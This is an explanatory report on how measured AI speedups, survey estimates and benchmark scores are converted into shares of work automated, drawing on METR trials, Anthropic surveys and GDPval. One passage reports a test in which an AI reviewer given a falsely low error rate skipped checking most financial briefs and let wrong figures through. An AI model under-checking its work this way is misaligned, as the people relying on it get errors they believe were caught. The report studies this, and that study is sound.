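# How measured AI productivity gains are converted into shares of work automated

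## The quantities being converted

People who forecast economic growth, or the date at which AI could take over AI research, need to know the share of existing work that AI now does in people's place. Few organizations measure that share directly, so forecasters mostly calculate it from other measurements. Researchers who run field trials time people at a task with and without AI and report a speedup. Workers who answer surveys estimate the hours that AI saves them. Developers of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, count how many of the tasks an AI system completes. To convert these results into a share of work automated, forecasters make assumptions about which tasks the original study covered and what people did with the time they saved.

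### Speedup, time saved and completion rate

A speedup is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. Time saved is the fraction of the original time that the worker no longer needs. Each follows from the other:

time saved = 1 − 1/speedup

Someone who works 1.5 times as fast (a speedup of 1.5) finishes a 60-minute task in 40 minutes, saving 33% of the time. Saving 50% takes a speedup of 2, though "1.5 times as fast" is easily misread as "50% less time". At higher speedups, further increases save less additional time. A speedup of 5 saves 80% of the time, and a speedup of 10 saves 90%. A slowdown gives a speedup below 1. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, found with data from early 2025 that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% (METR 2026). If their tasks took 20% longer, the speedup was 0.83 and the time saved was minus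 20%.

Averaging the speedups on individual tasks can misstate the overall speedup. Suppose two tasks each took nine hours, and with AI one still takes nine hours while the other takes one. The mean of the two speedups (1 and 9) is 5, but the total time falls from 18 hours to 10, a speedup of only 1.8. Fractions of time saved can be averaged correctly if each task is weighted by its original hours. In this example, the savings of 0% and 89% average to 44%, which is the fraction of total time saved.

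The baseline also needs checking, because a speedup may be measured against an older AI model rather than against no AI. In the pilot behind METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training script. Those using Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that users of Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 reached in eight. That is a speedup of 1.8 over Opus 4.6, or a 45% time saving. The speedup over no AI would be 1.8 multiplied by Opus 4.6's own speedup over no AI. If that were 1.5, the total would be 2.7.

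Hours saved in a survey have to be divided by the hours the work would have taken without AI. A worker who saves four hours a week and still works 40 has done what used to be 44 hours of work, so the saving is 9% and the speedup is 1.1. Some surveys ask for multipliers instead. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, which converts to a 67% time saving. The median multiplier for the value of their work was lower, between 1.4 and 2, depending on the wording of the question. METR had expected this gap because people with AI take on quick tasks they would otherwise have skipped. It therefore separates time saved on the old mix of tasks, time saved on the new mix, and the gain in value. These survey figures are self-reported, and in METR's early-2025 trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI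 on their task times by an average of 40 percentage points.

A completion rate is further from a share of work than either of these, because it doesn't measure people working. The best-known use of completion rates is METR's "time horizon". Transformer's *Against the METR graph* explains that METR fits a logistic curve to a model's average success rate on each task and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The tasks can all be scored automatically and involve no interaction with other agents, which excludes much of what people do at work. Completing 60% of a benchmark would equal completing 60% of a job only if the benchmark contained each kind of task in proportion to the hours people spend on it, and if finding and repairing the failed 40% took no extra time.

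### Share of what

The share automated is the fraction of pre-AI work that AI now does with little or no human time, weighted by a stated measure such as hours or wages. The choice of weight can change the share several-fold. In a hypothetical law office, a clerk earns $25 an hour and a lawyer earns $100. Each works 40 hours a week, and their two jobs together consist of ten kinds of task. AI takes over six of the clerk's tasks, which used to take 20 hours a week. The share automated is then 60% by number of tasks, 25% by hours (20 of 80) and 10% by wages ($500 of $5,000).

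Economists tend to prefer to weight tasks by wages, since pay roughly reflects what the work contributes to the economy. METR (2026) discusses one wage-weighted figure, Tamkin and McCrory's estimate that people regularly use Anthropic's chatbot Claude for about 11% of the tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks. This is the share of tasks on which people use AI, which could be much larger than the share that AI has automated.

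Lines of code are the most quoted denominator in AI companies and probably the most misleading. The total is the code that exists now, which AI has inflated. A programmer who still writes the usual 1,000 lines a week by hand, and has AI add 9,000 lines of throwaway scripts, can truthfully say that AI writes 90% of the code, though it has automated none of the old job. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI was writing 90% of the code on many of the company's teams. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the company-wide share nearer 50% for merged code, meaning code that goes into a shared codebase, and closer to 90% for all code of any use, including scripts run only once.

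Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the share of merged code had risen to more than 80% by May 2026, and that the typical engineer was merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. But as Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out, this doesn't mean that 8 times as much research is getting done, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. The Redwood post goes further, saying that nobody knows how to convert a share of code into a speedup for engineers.

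### Augmentation and automation

A task is augmented when a person does it faster with AI, and automated when it no longer needs the person's time. A speedup alone does not show which has happened.

The same measured speedup can correspond to different shares of work automated. For example, a team of ten engineers might work 400 hours a week, completing 100 coding tasks and 100 other tasks (design, reading results, meetings) at two hours each. AI then cuts the human time spent on the coding tasks from 200 hours to 50. If it does this by helping with every coding task, so that each takes half an hour, the share automated is zero because every task still needs an engineer. If AI instead completes 75 of the coding tasks alone and the engineers do the other 25 at the old pace, it has automated 75% of the coding and 37.5% of the team's original hours. In both cases the team's total time falls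 from 400 hours to 250, a speedup of 1.6. Amdahl's law, the standard formula relating an overall speedup to the part of a process that got faster, can convert the 1.6 into a share only after someone has decided which case applies.

In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, Amodei says that a company whose code is 90% AI-written usually needs "just as many software engineers", and possibly more, because the engineers move to review, supervision and the hardest problems. By his account, AI has automated most of the code writing and augmented the engineers.

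Anthropic now tries to capture these differences of degree by rating how much of its AI R&D (the research and engineering of building new AI systems) AI performs. The rating appears in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to work that AI does entirely alone. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), gives the results for August 2026. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. It led about 26%, which means roughly that it did most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervised. Over 90% was at least collaborative. The share automated at one company in one month was therefore 0%, 26% or more than 90%, depending on which level counts as automated. The 26% comes closest to "little or no human time",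 although supervision takes time too.

### Four notions of uplift

Uplift is the factor by which AI raises the productivity of a worker or a group. In April 2026, the system card, or safety report, for Anthropic's model Mythos Preview gave a productivity uplift of 4x based on a staff survey. Almost no detail about the survey's questions was public. In response, AI risk researcher Ryan Greenblatt separated four things people mean by uplift claims in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*.

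We can use the imagined team to compare the four quantities. Suppose AI helps with every coding task, so that each takes half an hour, and the engineers still spend half their week on coding. They now finish 400 coding tasks and the same 100 other tasks, and AI writes 90% of the lines of code.

| Notion | Question | Figure for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Serial labor acceleration | How many times faster would everyone have to work, without AI, to be as productive as they are with it? | 2x |
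| Parallel labor acceleration | How many times larger would the team have to be, without AI, to be as productive? | 4x |
| Current work acceleration | How many times longer would this week's work have taken without AI? | 2.5x |
| Fraction of work done by AI | What part of the work does AI do? | 90% of lines, 0% of whole tasks |

Current work acceleration is the time a set of tasks would have taken without AI divided by the time it took with AI. At two hours each, this week's 500 tasks would have taken 1,000 hours without AI. The team did them in 400 hours, so the acceleration is 2.5.

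Serial labor acceleration depends on how the extra code is valued. The table uses a formula from a worked example by METR, in which value is the square root of the product of the two kinds of output. By this formula, the value of the team's output rose from 100 to 200. Without AI, engineers working at double speed would produce the same value by finishing 200 tasks of each kind, so serial labor acceleration is 2. If the 300 additional coding tasks were worth nothing, serial labor acceleration would be 1, but current work acceleration would still be 2.5.

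The parallel figure depends on how well work divides among people. The table assumes that a team without AI must quadruple in size to double its useful output. The exact ratio is invented, but extra people generally help less than extra speed. Epoch AI gives the example of a robot factory, which cannot double its productivity in ten minutes no matter how many engineers join, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026) makes the same point about AI labs. Cotra describes a tenfold uplift as every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched it by hiring any number of people. A claim of "4x" is therefore much weaker if it means four times the staff than if it means four times the speed.

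Greenblatt finds the fraction of work done by AI confusing even to define, because people may spend a lot of time learning enough about a problem to tell the AI what to do, and it is unclear how to count that time.

A commenter on the Redwood Research post called current work acceleration and the fraction of work relatively useless because neither reflects how AI changes what a company works on. The commenter thought the two labor accelerations were better but still imperfect. Sped-up staff without AI would write less code and do more of everything else. In the engineer example, they complete 200 coding tasks and 200 other tasks, compared with 400 and 100 for engineers with AI. Someone still has to judge whether the two sets of tasks are worth the same.

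Survey respondents probably do not keep these notions apart. METR asked 349 workers how long equally valuable work would have taken them without AI, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to replace them. Answers to the second question should be larger because it is about parallel labor, but METR did not clearly find that they were. This suggests that many respondents were giving a general impression of how much AI helps.

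This difference has a large effect on forecasts. Greenblatt's low-confidence guess at the time was that Anthropic's serial labor acceleration was about 1.55. If he had believed that the reported 4x was serial, he would have cut his median estimate of the time until the Automated Coder milestone from 4 years to about 1.3. That milestone is the point at which a leading lab would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI.

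### Who uses the conversion, and its steps

Timeline modelers like Greenblatt use uplift to judge how close AI is to automating AI research. Others directly extrapolate the share of work automated. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a projection by Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's ratings that near-full automation is plausible by the end of 2027.

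Growth economists need the share of work automated across the whole economy, and they differ widely on how it would affect growth. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl contrast Daron Acemoglu, who estimates that AI will add at most 0.55% to total factor productivity (output for given labor and capital) over ten years, with Chad Jones, who has explored a thought experiment in which growth accelerates to perhaps 10% a year. Acemoglu's figure builds on the share of tasks that AI affects and the saving on each, so an error in that share directly affects his estimate.

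AI companies use the conversion to apply their own safety thresholds. Anthropic's threshold, as Cotra summarizes it, is met when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. That threshold concerns the pace of progress, while staff surveys concern labor. Greenblatt had pointed out the difference in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*: employees who run 5 times faster need not produce research 5 times faster, because computing power may be an input too. In May 2026 METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. Six months later METR had much better data, because Anthropic had opened internal records to the assessors for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI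 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). By Mowshowitz's account, they found progress running at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the early warning threshold by mid-July.

A full conversion from a measured gain to a forecast goes through these steps:

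1. Work out which kind of uplift the study measured, and against what baseline.
2. Subtract the time people spend on reviewing AI output, correcting it and recovering from failures.
3. Add any gain or loss in the quality of the work.
4. Choose a formula, such as Amdahl's law, and solve it for the share automated.
5. Allow for people moving their time toward the tasks that AI has made cheap.
6. Weight the tasks, usually by wages, to get from one job or company to the economy.
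7. Rate tasks directly for how far AI has automated them, and compare the result with the share inferred from uplift.
8. For AI R&D, convert faster researchers into faster AI progress.
9. Project the result forward to full automation.

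## Working out which kind of uplift a study measured

AI sped up the imagined team of ten engineers by 1.6 on the work they used to do and by 2.5 on the work they now choose to do, while the value of their output doubled. In a note from May 2026, METR calls these three figures uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value, and argues that under some simplifying assumptions they come in a fixed order:

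uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

The share automated is a fraction of the work people did before AI, so converting a speedup into a share requires the uplift on old tasks, which few studies measure. Putting the team's 2.5 into the time-saved formula would give a saving of 60% of the hours the old work took, when AI had saved 37.5%.

### Documents and pull requests

In METR's example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day on documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). Each document or pull request takes an hour, and the engineer finishes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

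The old tasks took 8 hours and would now take 6, so the uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or +33%. The new tasks take 8 hours and would have taken 12 without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or +50%. The uplift in value is between the two, and its size depends on how well extra pull requests make up for missing documents. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from 4 to 5.66, or +41%.

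If documents and pull requests were instead useful only in pairs, the engineer would produce five and a third of each, in the same proportion as before, and all three measures would be +33%. The measures differ only because people change what they work on.

The measures differ widely when AI greatly changes how long some tasks take relative to others. In the more extreme version of the example, a pull request took five hours before AI and takes one hour with it, while a document takes an hour either way. The formula for value is the same, so the engineer again splits the day equally between the two tasks. That used to yield 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request, and now yields 4 of each.

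| What the engineer produces | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old tasks (4 documents, 0.8 pull requests) | 8 | 4.8 | +67% |
| The old value, by the cheapest mix of tasks | 8 | 3.6 | +124% |
| The new tasks (4 documents, 4 pull requests) | 24 | 8 | +200% |

The time saved is 40% by the first row and 67% by the last, for the same person with the same tool.

### The index-number argument

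Economists encountered this problem in measuring the cost of living. When prices change, people buy more of what has become relatively cheap, so the increase in the cost of their old basket overstates how much worse off they are. METR credits the inequalities to A. A. Konüs, who published them in 1924. *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* (Diewert, 2021) still starts from the Konüs index for a single household. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) replaces prices with the hours each task takes, and the household's budget with the working day.

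Uplift in value is the fewest hours someone would need to produce a given amount of value without AI, divided by the fewest hours they would need with AI. In each case, the person chooses the best mix of tasks.

Before AI, the engineer had already picked the best mix of tasks, so eight hours was the least time needed to produce the old value. With AI, repeating the old tasks would still produce that value, but another mix may now be faster, so uplift on old tasks cannot exceed uplift in value. In the extreme example, the old tasks take 4.8 hours, an uplift of about 1.7, while 1.79 documents and 1.79 pull requests are worth just as much and take only 3.6 hours, an uplift of about 2.2.

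Measuring uplift on the engineer's new tasks overstates the uplift in value. With AI, these tasks are the best use of eight hours. Doing the same tasks by hand would take 24 hours, a ratio of 3. But an engineer without AI wouldn't choose that mix of tasks, because each pull request would take five hours. They would instead write about nine documents and 1.8 pull requests, which have the same value and take 17.9 hours. The uplift in value is therefore 17.9 divided by 8, or about 2.2.

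The argument assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide a fixed amount of time among tasks to get the most value. It also assumes that doubling every kind of output doubles the value. Without the second assumption, there are two uplifts in value, one for matching the old level of value and one for matching the new level. Uplift on old tasks is still at most the first, and uplift on new tasks is still at least the second, but no single number has to lie between the uplifts on old and new tasks.

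The first assumption is the one most likely to fail. METR notes that people allocate time by the uplift they perceive, which may differ from the actual uplift, and that they may use AI on a task for practice, expecting it to pay off later. Dividing a job into tasks is also partly arbitrary. If these factors shift people's time enough, uplift on new tasks can fall below uplift on old tasks. Suppose AI halves the time for a document but makes a one-hour pull request take 75 minutes, and the engineer believes that AI speeds up pull requests and slows down documents. They switch to spending seven hours on pull requests and one on documents. The old tasks would have gone 14% faster with AI, but the new tasks go 5% slower, and value drops by 16%. Such a mistake is plausible, since experienced developers have been wrong about whether AI sped up or slowed down their own work.

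### Cadillac tasks

The gap between uplift on new tasks and uplift in value is widest for what METR calls Cadillac tasks, which someone does only because AI has made them quick, and which are worth far less than the time they would have taken by hand. Cunningham and Whitfill, who wrote the formal note, describe how one of them began building personal apps once Anthropic's Opus 4.5 could produce a working one at the first attempt, because with earlier tools it hadn't been worth the effort. They warn against concluding that his productivity had soared, even though work that would have taken months now took minutes. He had built almost no such apps before, which is evidence that they weren't worth much to him compared with the effort.

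For example, suppose an app takes 100 hours to build by hand and one hour with AI, and someone who had never built one now builds five. The old-task measure puts the time saved at zero, while the new-task measure puts it at 495 hours. Each app must have been worth less than 100 hours of their time, or they would have built it already. If each was worth three hours, the true gain is ten hours, and the new-task measure overstates it about fifty-fold. Cunningham and Whitfill show the same thing with a demand curve, which plots how often someone would do a task against the time it takes. The gain in value is the area under the curve between the old and new times. The old-task measure multiplies the time saved per task by the old number of tasks, and the new-task measure multiplies it by the new number. When the old number is close to zero and the new number is large, the overstatement has no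 upper limit.

A few hours a week spent on work that would have taken far longer without AI is enough to distort an average. In its 2026 survey report, METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week using AI to make a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI helps with nothing else, that person's uplift on new tasks is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9.

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. They also said they used Claude in 59% of their work, so very roughly 16% of all their work was extra. Not all of the extra work was of low value. It included documentation, testing, nice-to-have dashboards, and exploratory work that would not have been cost-effective by hand. But because they would not have done this work without Claude, a forecaster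 shouldn't count the time AI "saved" on it toward the share of work automated.

### Trials that time people

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial in which AI slowed developers down. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each listed real issues to work on, such as bug reports and feature requests, and forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each issue, whether the developer could use AI. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

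Across 246 issues, developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, a speedup of 0.84. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%, which would be a speedup of 1.25. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning experts 38%.

This trial is useful for conversion because the developers fixed their tasks before AI use was randomly assigned, so they could not invent Cadillac tasks after learning that AI was available. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code, commits or pull requests, and found increases of 14% to 51%. Becker and colleagues point out that people with AI may write longer code that does the same thing, or split one change into several. There is a hint of this in their own data. Developers were slower on issues where AI was allowed, yet they wrote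 47% more lines of code per forecast hour of work, so a study that counted lines would have reported a large gain.

METR's result is close to an uplift on old tasks, but not exactly that. The developers chose their issues in 2025, knowing they would have AI for about half of them, and METR thinks its trials plausibly covered a mix of tasks somewhere between the pre-AI and post-AI mixes. This probably made little difference in early 2025, because people did not seem to be changing their tasks because of AI then, and without such changes the three measures of uplift are equal.

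However, the trial covered only one kind of old task. The projects were mature, averaging over a million lines of code, and the developers knew them very well. Becker and colleagues found evidence that both facts contributed to the slowdown, and say their results are consistent with substantial speedups on new projects or in unfamiliar code. They also measured the effect of allowing developers to use AI, rather than the effect of using it. In the screen recordings they labeled, developers used no AI on 16% of the issues where it was allowed. The figure is for tools from early 2025, which are now long out of date.

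METR (2026) tried to update it with a similar experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers, 10 of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. By then many developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code, which carry out a task over many steps with little prompting. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% among the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and 4% among the new recruits (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). These estimates convert to speedups of 1.22 and 1.04, but both intervals include no effect.

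METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because of who took part and what they submitted. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably kept others away. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 hours on their own.

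Leaving out a single task like that can greatly lower the measured speedup. Suppose a developer submits eight tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI cuts that time by 4%. The developer holds back a ninth task that takes 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. The measured speedup is 1.04, but it would be 2.1 with the ninth task included.

For this reason METR calls its estimate a likely lower bound. That is clearest for uplift on new tasks. If the developer would never have spent 20 hours on the ninth task before AI, it was not an old task, and leaving it out does not bias the uplift on old tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the same data, supports the idea that AI helps more on the missing tasks. It estimated a 6% speedup overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.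 The best-performing developer had an estimated speedup of 25%, though some of that could be chance. If these gaps carry over to the tasks that nobody submitted, the estimate is biased, but the submitted data can't show by how much.

Developers also had trouble reporting their time when they used agents, because they often worked on something unrelated while the agent ran. Suppose a developer works on two tasks side by side for three hours and logs three hours for each. If each task would have taken three hours by hand, the developer has done six hours of work in three, a speedup of 2, but the log shows no speedup. A developer who logs only the minutes spent typing instructions overstates the speedup.

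Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the task themselves. In METR's pilot with the training script, everyone had the same task, so nobody could switch to work that suited their AI model. But the result applies only to that task. Converting it into an uplift for a researcher's old tasks would require knowing how much of the job resembles speeding up a script.

### Surveys

Surveys avoid the problem of people who won't work without AI, but they rely on respondents to imagine doing so. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median gain in speed (3x) exceeded the median gain in value (1.4x to 2x), which fits the inequality. METR was surprised that the gap was not larger, given cases like the website.

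When a survey asks how much AI speeds people up, they may think of the tasks they would have done anyway or the tasks they do now. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys thought of the tasks they do now. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, respondents reported an average productivity gain of 50%, but within most kinds of task they reported spending only slightly less time while producing considerably more. Most of that gain is additional output, so it doesn't mean they saved a third of their old hours.

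Asking about value instead gets closer to what a company cares about, but the question is harder to answer. METR asked it in three ways. One version asked how long equally valuable work would take without AI, and another asked what fraction of the value would remain without it. The answers to these two should have been roughly reciprocals of each other, but they differed noticeably. Respondents estimated the value multiplier at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027.

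These answers may be too high. The lowest came from METR's own staff, who know that developers in Becker and colleagues' trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. The staff may be correcting for this, or overcorrecting. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have unusual views on AI. According to METR, Becker and colleagues' trial is the only study to have compared a survey and a field experiment on the same people and the same measure. Subtracting its 40-point overestimate from the results of a 2026 survey would be rash, because both the tools and the ways of using them have changed.

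### Estimates from transcripts and merged code

An easier approach is to have a language model estimate how long the things people produced with AI would have taken without it. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) did this for 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven METR technical staff in January 2026. Depending on the person, the estimated time without AI was 1.5 to 13 times the time actually spent.

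This is an uplift on new tasks, and only those for which people chose to use Claude Code. METR treats it as a soft upper bound. In a small check on one person's work, tasks they would not have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time. The model's time estimates also tended to be longer than people's, partly because staff are faster at their own specialties than a generic experienced engineer. When several staff members estimated their own speedups for a few days, all their estimates were lower than the model's.

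Converting such a figure into an uplift for a whole day also requires knowing whether coding's share of the day was measured before AI or with it, which is easy to overlook. METR gives the example of a researcher who now spends four hours coding, with a time savings factor of 4, and four hours in meetings. The day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the uplift is 2.5. If coding also took up half of the day before AI, the uplift on old tasks is only 1.6, as it was for the team of engineers.

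Among the seven staff members, those who ran more agents at once tended to have higher factors. The person with the highest factor averaged at least 2.3 main agents on active days, compared with 1.05 to 1.5 for everyone else. METR takes this as a sign that its trials may have missed some of what AI can do, because they timed issues one at a time. It could also mean that people give the extra agents less valuable work.

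Epoch AI applied the method to OpenAI's public repository for Codex, its coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and Epoch added up the estimated hours per day for each of 41 core contributors. The total exceeded 24 hours on 8% of contributor-days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

Epoch AI says to treat the estimates only as an upper bound on time saved, so they don't prove a speedup of 3 or more, even though no engineer could produce that much in a day by hand. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or built something simpler, and some of the code might not have been worth writing. The estimates are also rough. For the typical pull request, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. These days were also exceptional, since the merged work came to less than 12 hours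 on about three-quarters of contributor-days in the same quarter. Epoch did not measure how long the contributors actually worked, so the data can't be used to calculate an average speedup to convert. The increase over time is better evidence than the level, though the 2% comes from only 101 contributor-days, and the share was under 1% in the following quarter.

### A procedure for sorting a result

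Four questions are usually enough to place a new figure.

1. Which mix of tasks does it cover? If someone started from work done with AI and asked how long it would have taken by hand, the figure is an uplift on new tasks. If they started from a list of pre-AI work, it is an uplift on old tasks. That can still go wrong if the list consists of broad categories, because people may shift toward the easiest work within each one (this is METR's main objection to Anthropic's estimate for the whole economy).
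2. Who selected the tasks, and when? Developers who choose before they know whether they will have AI cannot add Cadillac tasks afterwards, but they can leave out the tasks they dread doing by hand. Researchers who set the task prevent both, and then have to show that it resembles the job.
3. Is it time or value? A gain in value is normally an upper bound on the uplift on old tasks. A gain in time could be on either side of the gain in value, depending on the answer to question 1.
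4. Which way does the bias run? Optimistic self-reports and Cadillac tasks push the figure above the uplift on old tasks. Double-counted hours push it below, and so do missing tasks, if people would have done them before AI. When a study has biases in both directions, they can't be assumed to cancel.

The 3x speed figure from METR's survey converts to a 67% time saving, but only on the tasks respondents had in mind. Those probably included tasks they do now, which they chose with AI available. Their answers about value give a tighter limit. If the inequality holds, the uplift on their old tasks is at most 1.4 to 2, and the time saved on those tasks is at most 29% to 50%. Even this range relies on self-reports that are probably too high. It also relies on group medians, and an inequality that holds for each person need not hold for those.

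## Subtracting the cost of review, correction and failure

An AI system that completes 70% of the tasks people give it does not save 70% of their time. Someone has to explain each task, check the result, and do the failed 30% by hand. If the reviewer catches every failure and starts those tasks again from scratch, then on average

expected human time = instructing + reviewing + (1 − success rate) × redoing

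Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, or 5 minutes to explain to the AI and 10 to review. If the AI succeeds 70% of the time and failures are redone by hand, the expected time is 5 + 10 + 0.3 × 60, or 33 minutes. That saves 45% of the time, a speedup of about 1.8. A 20-minute task with the same overheads and success rate takes 5 + 10 + 0.3 × 20, or 21 minutes, a minute longer than doing it by hand.

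The formula leaves out the time the AI spends working, on the assumption that the person does something else meanwhile. If they wait instead, the waiting time has to be added.

### The break-even success rate

When redoing a task takes as long as it would have taken originally, the formula simplifies to

time saved = success rate − (instructing + reviewing) ÷ original time

The share of time AI saves can therefore be no higher than its success rate, and it reaches that rate only if instructing and reviewing take no time. AI saves time only when its success rate is higher than the fraction of the original time spent instructing it and reviewing its work. If that takes 15 minutes, the break-even success rate is 25% for the 60-minute task and 75% for the 20-minute task. At a 70% success rate, the shortest task worth handing over takes about 21 minutes by hand.

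Suppose someone's eight-hour day consists of six long tasks and six short ones. Giving all twelve to the AI would save 33% of the day, and giving it only the long ones would save 34%. A benchmark made of the same twelve tasks would report 70%.

### Repairs and second attempts

People often fix a flawed draft instead of throwing it away. If a repair takes a third of the task's original time, the 60-minute task needs 21 minutes on average, and the saving rises from 45% to 65%. The 20-minute task goes from a small loss to a saving of 15%. Repairs can take longer than starting over, for example when an engineer first has to understand code they didn't write. Someone who recognizes this in time will redo the task, so the basic formula gives an upper limit on the average time.

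Another option is to send the task back to the AI. If every attempt has the same 70% chance of success, trying until one works takes 15 ÷ 0.7, or about 21 minutes, for either task. That is less than the 33 minutes for the long task, but it still loses time on the short one.

A second attempt is worth making if its chance of success is above the break-even rate. That chance may be well below 70%, because tasks that failed once are disproportionately ones the AI does badly. If it is 20%, a second attempt at the 60-minute task takes 63 minutes on average, including the time to redo failed work by hand, so doing the task by hand straight away is faster. But people learn from the first failure and can write better instructions.

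### Failures that nobody catches

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers catch every failure. Suppose instead that they catch nine in ten, and that each missed failure later takes up ten hours of someone's time. The 60-minute task now takes 15 + 0.27 × 60 + 0.03 × 600, or 49 minutes, and the saving falls from 45% to 18%. A study that timed only the original worker would record 31 minutes, because nobody redoes a task whose failure they haven't noticed. That is less than the 33 minutes it would record if reviewers caught every failure, so worse checking would make the AI look more useful.

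*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) therefore proposes reporting time saved together with the number of extra errors that get through. Dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task gives a break-even time for fixing each error. In this example it is 29 ÷ 0.03 minutes, or about 16 hours, so AI is worth using if a missed error takes less time than that to fix. Only extra errors count, since people make mistakes without AI too.

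Lijo applied this to a trial by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI averaged 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% of them were right. Those with GPT-4 and an overview of prompting averaged 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. AI cut the time by 30%, but it was worthwhile only if catching and correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes of work.

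Reviewing time is also a choice, and Lijo models how a careful worker would make it. In the model, the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with the time spent checking. Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 to repair, and a missed one costs 600. Checking is then worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above 0.85%. Above that threshold,

best checking time = 5 × ln(error rate ÷ 0.85%)

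In the model, checking takes 18 minutes at an error rate of 30% and 6 minutes at 3%. Each tenfold reduction in errors removes about 11.5 minutes of checking, so going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy can reduce checking time as much as going from 90% to 99%, if the threshold is low enough. The model also implies that, above the threshold, a better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate. People check a better AI less, so 0.85% of tasks still end up with an undetected error.

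Workers who trust the AI too much appear to be the fastest. With the same numbers, someone who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes of their own time per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall after counting the time lost to missed errors (provided the true rate is above 8.5%). Lijo tested this by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 check short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When it gave 3%, the reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs kept a wrong figure. The test supports the prediction about excess trust, but not the smooth formula, because the reviewer nearly always checked either everything or nothing. It also provides little evidence about people, since the reviewer was one AI model with the costs written into its prompt.

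### GDPval's review-and-fix calculation

In OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, experts compare an AI model's work with a professional's on tasks from 44 occupations, without being told which is which. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses the results to estimate how much time and money AI could save. On the 220 publicly released tasks, a professional needed 404 minutes on average to complete a task, and an expert needed 109 minutes to assess the AI's version.

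In the "try once" calculation, the expert reviews one AI draft and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. In the repeated version, the expert keeps requesting and reviewing new drafts until one is good enough. Both calculations estimate the chance that a draft is good enough using the model's win rate, which is how often graders preferred its work to the professional's.

| Model | Win rate | Speed, no review | Speed, try once | Speed, repeated tries | Cost, try once | Cost, repeated tries |
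|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x | 0.90x | 0.53x |
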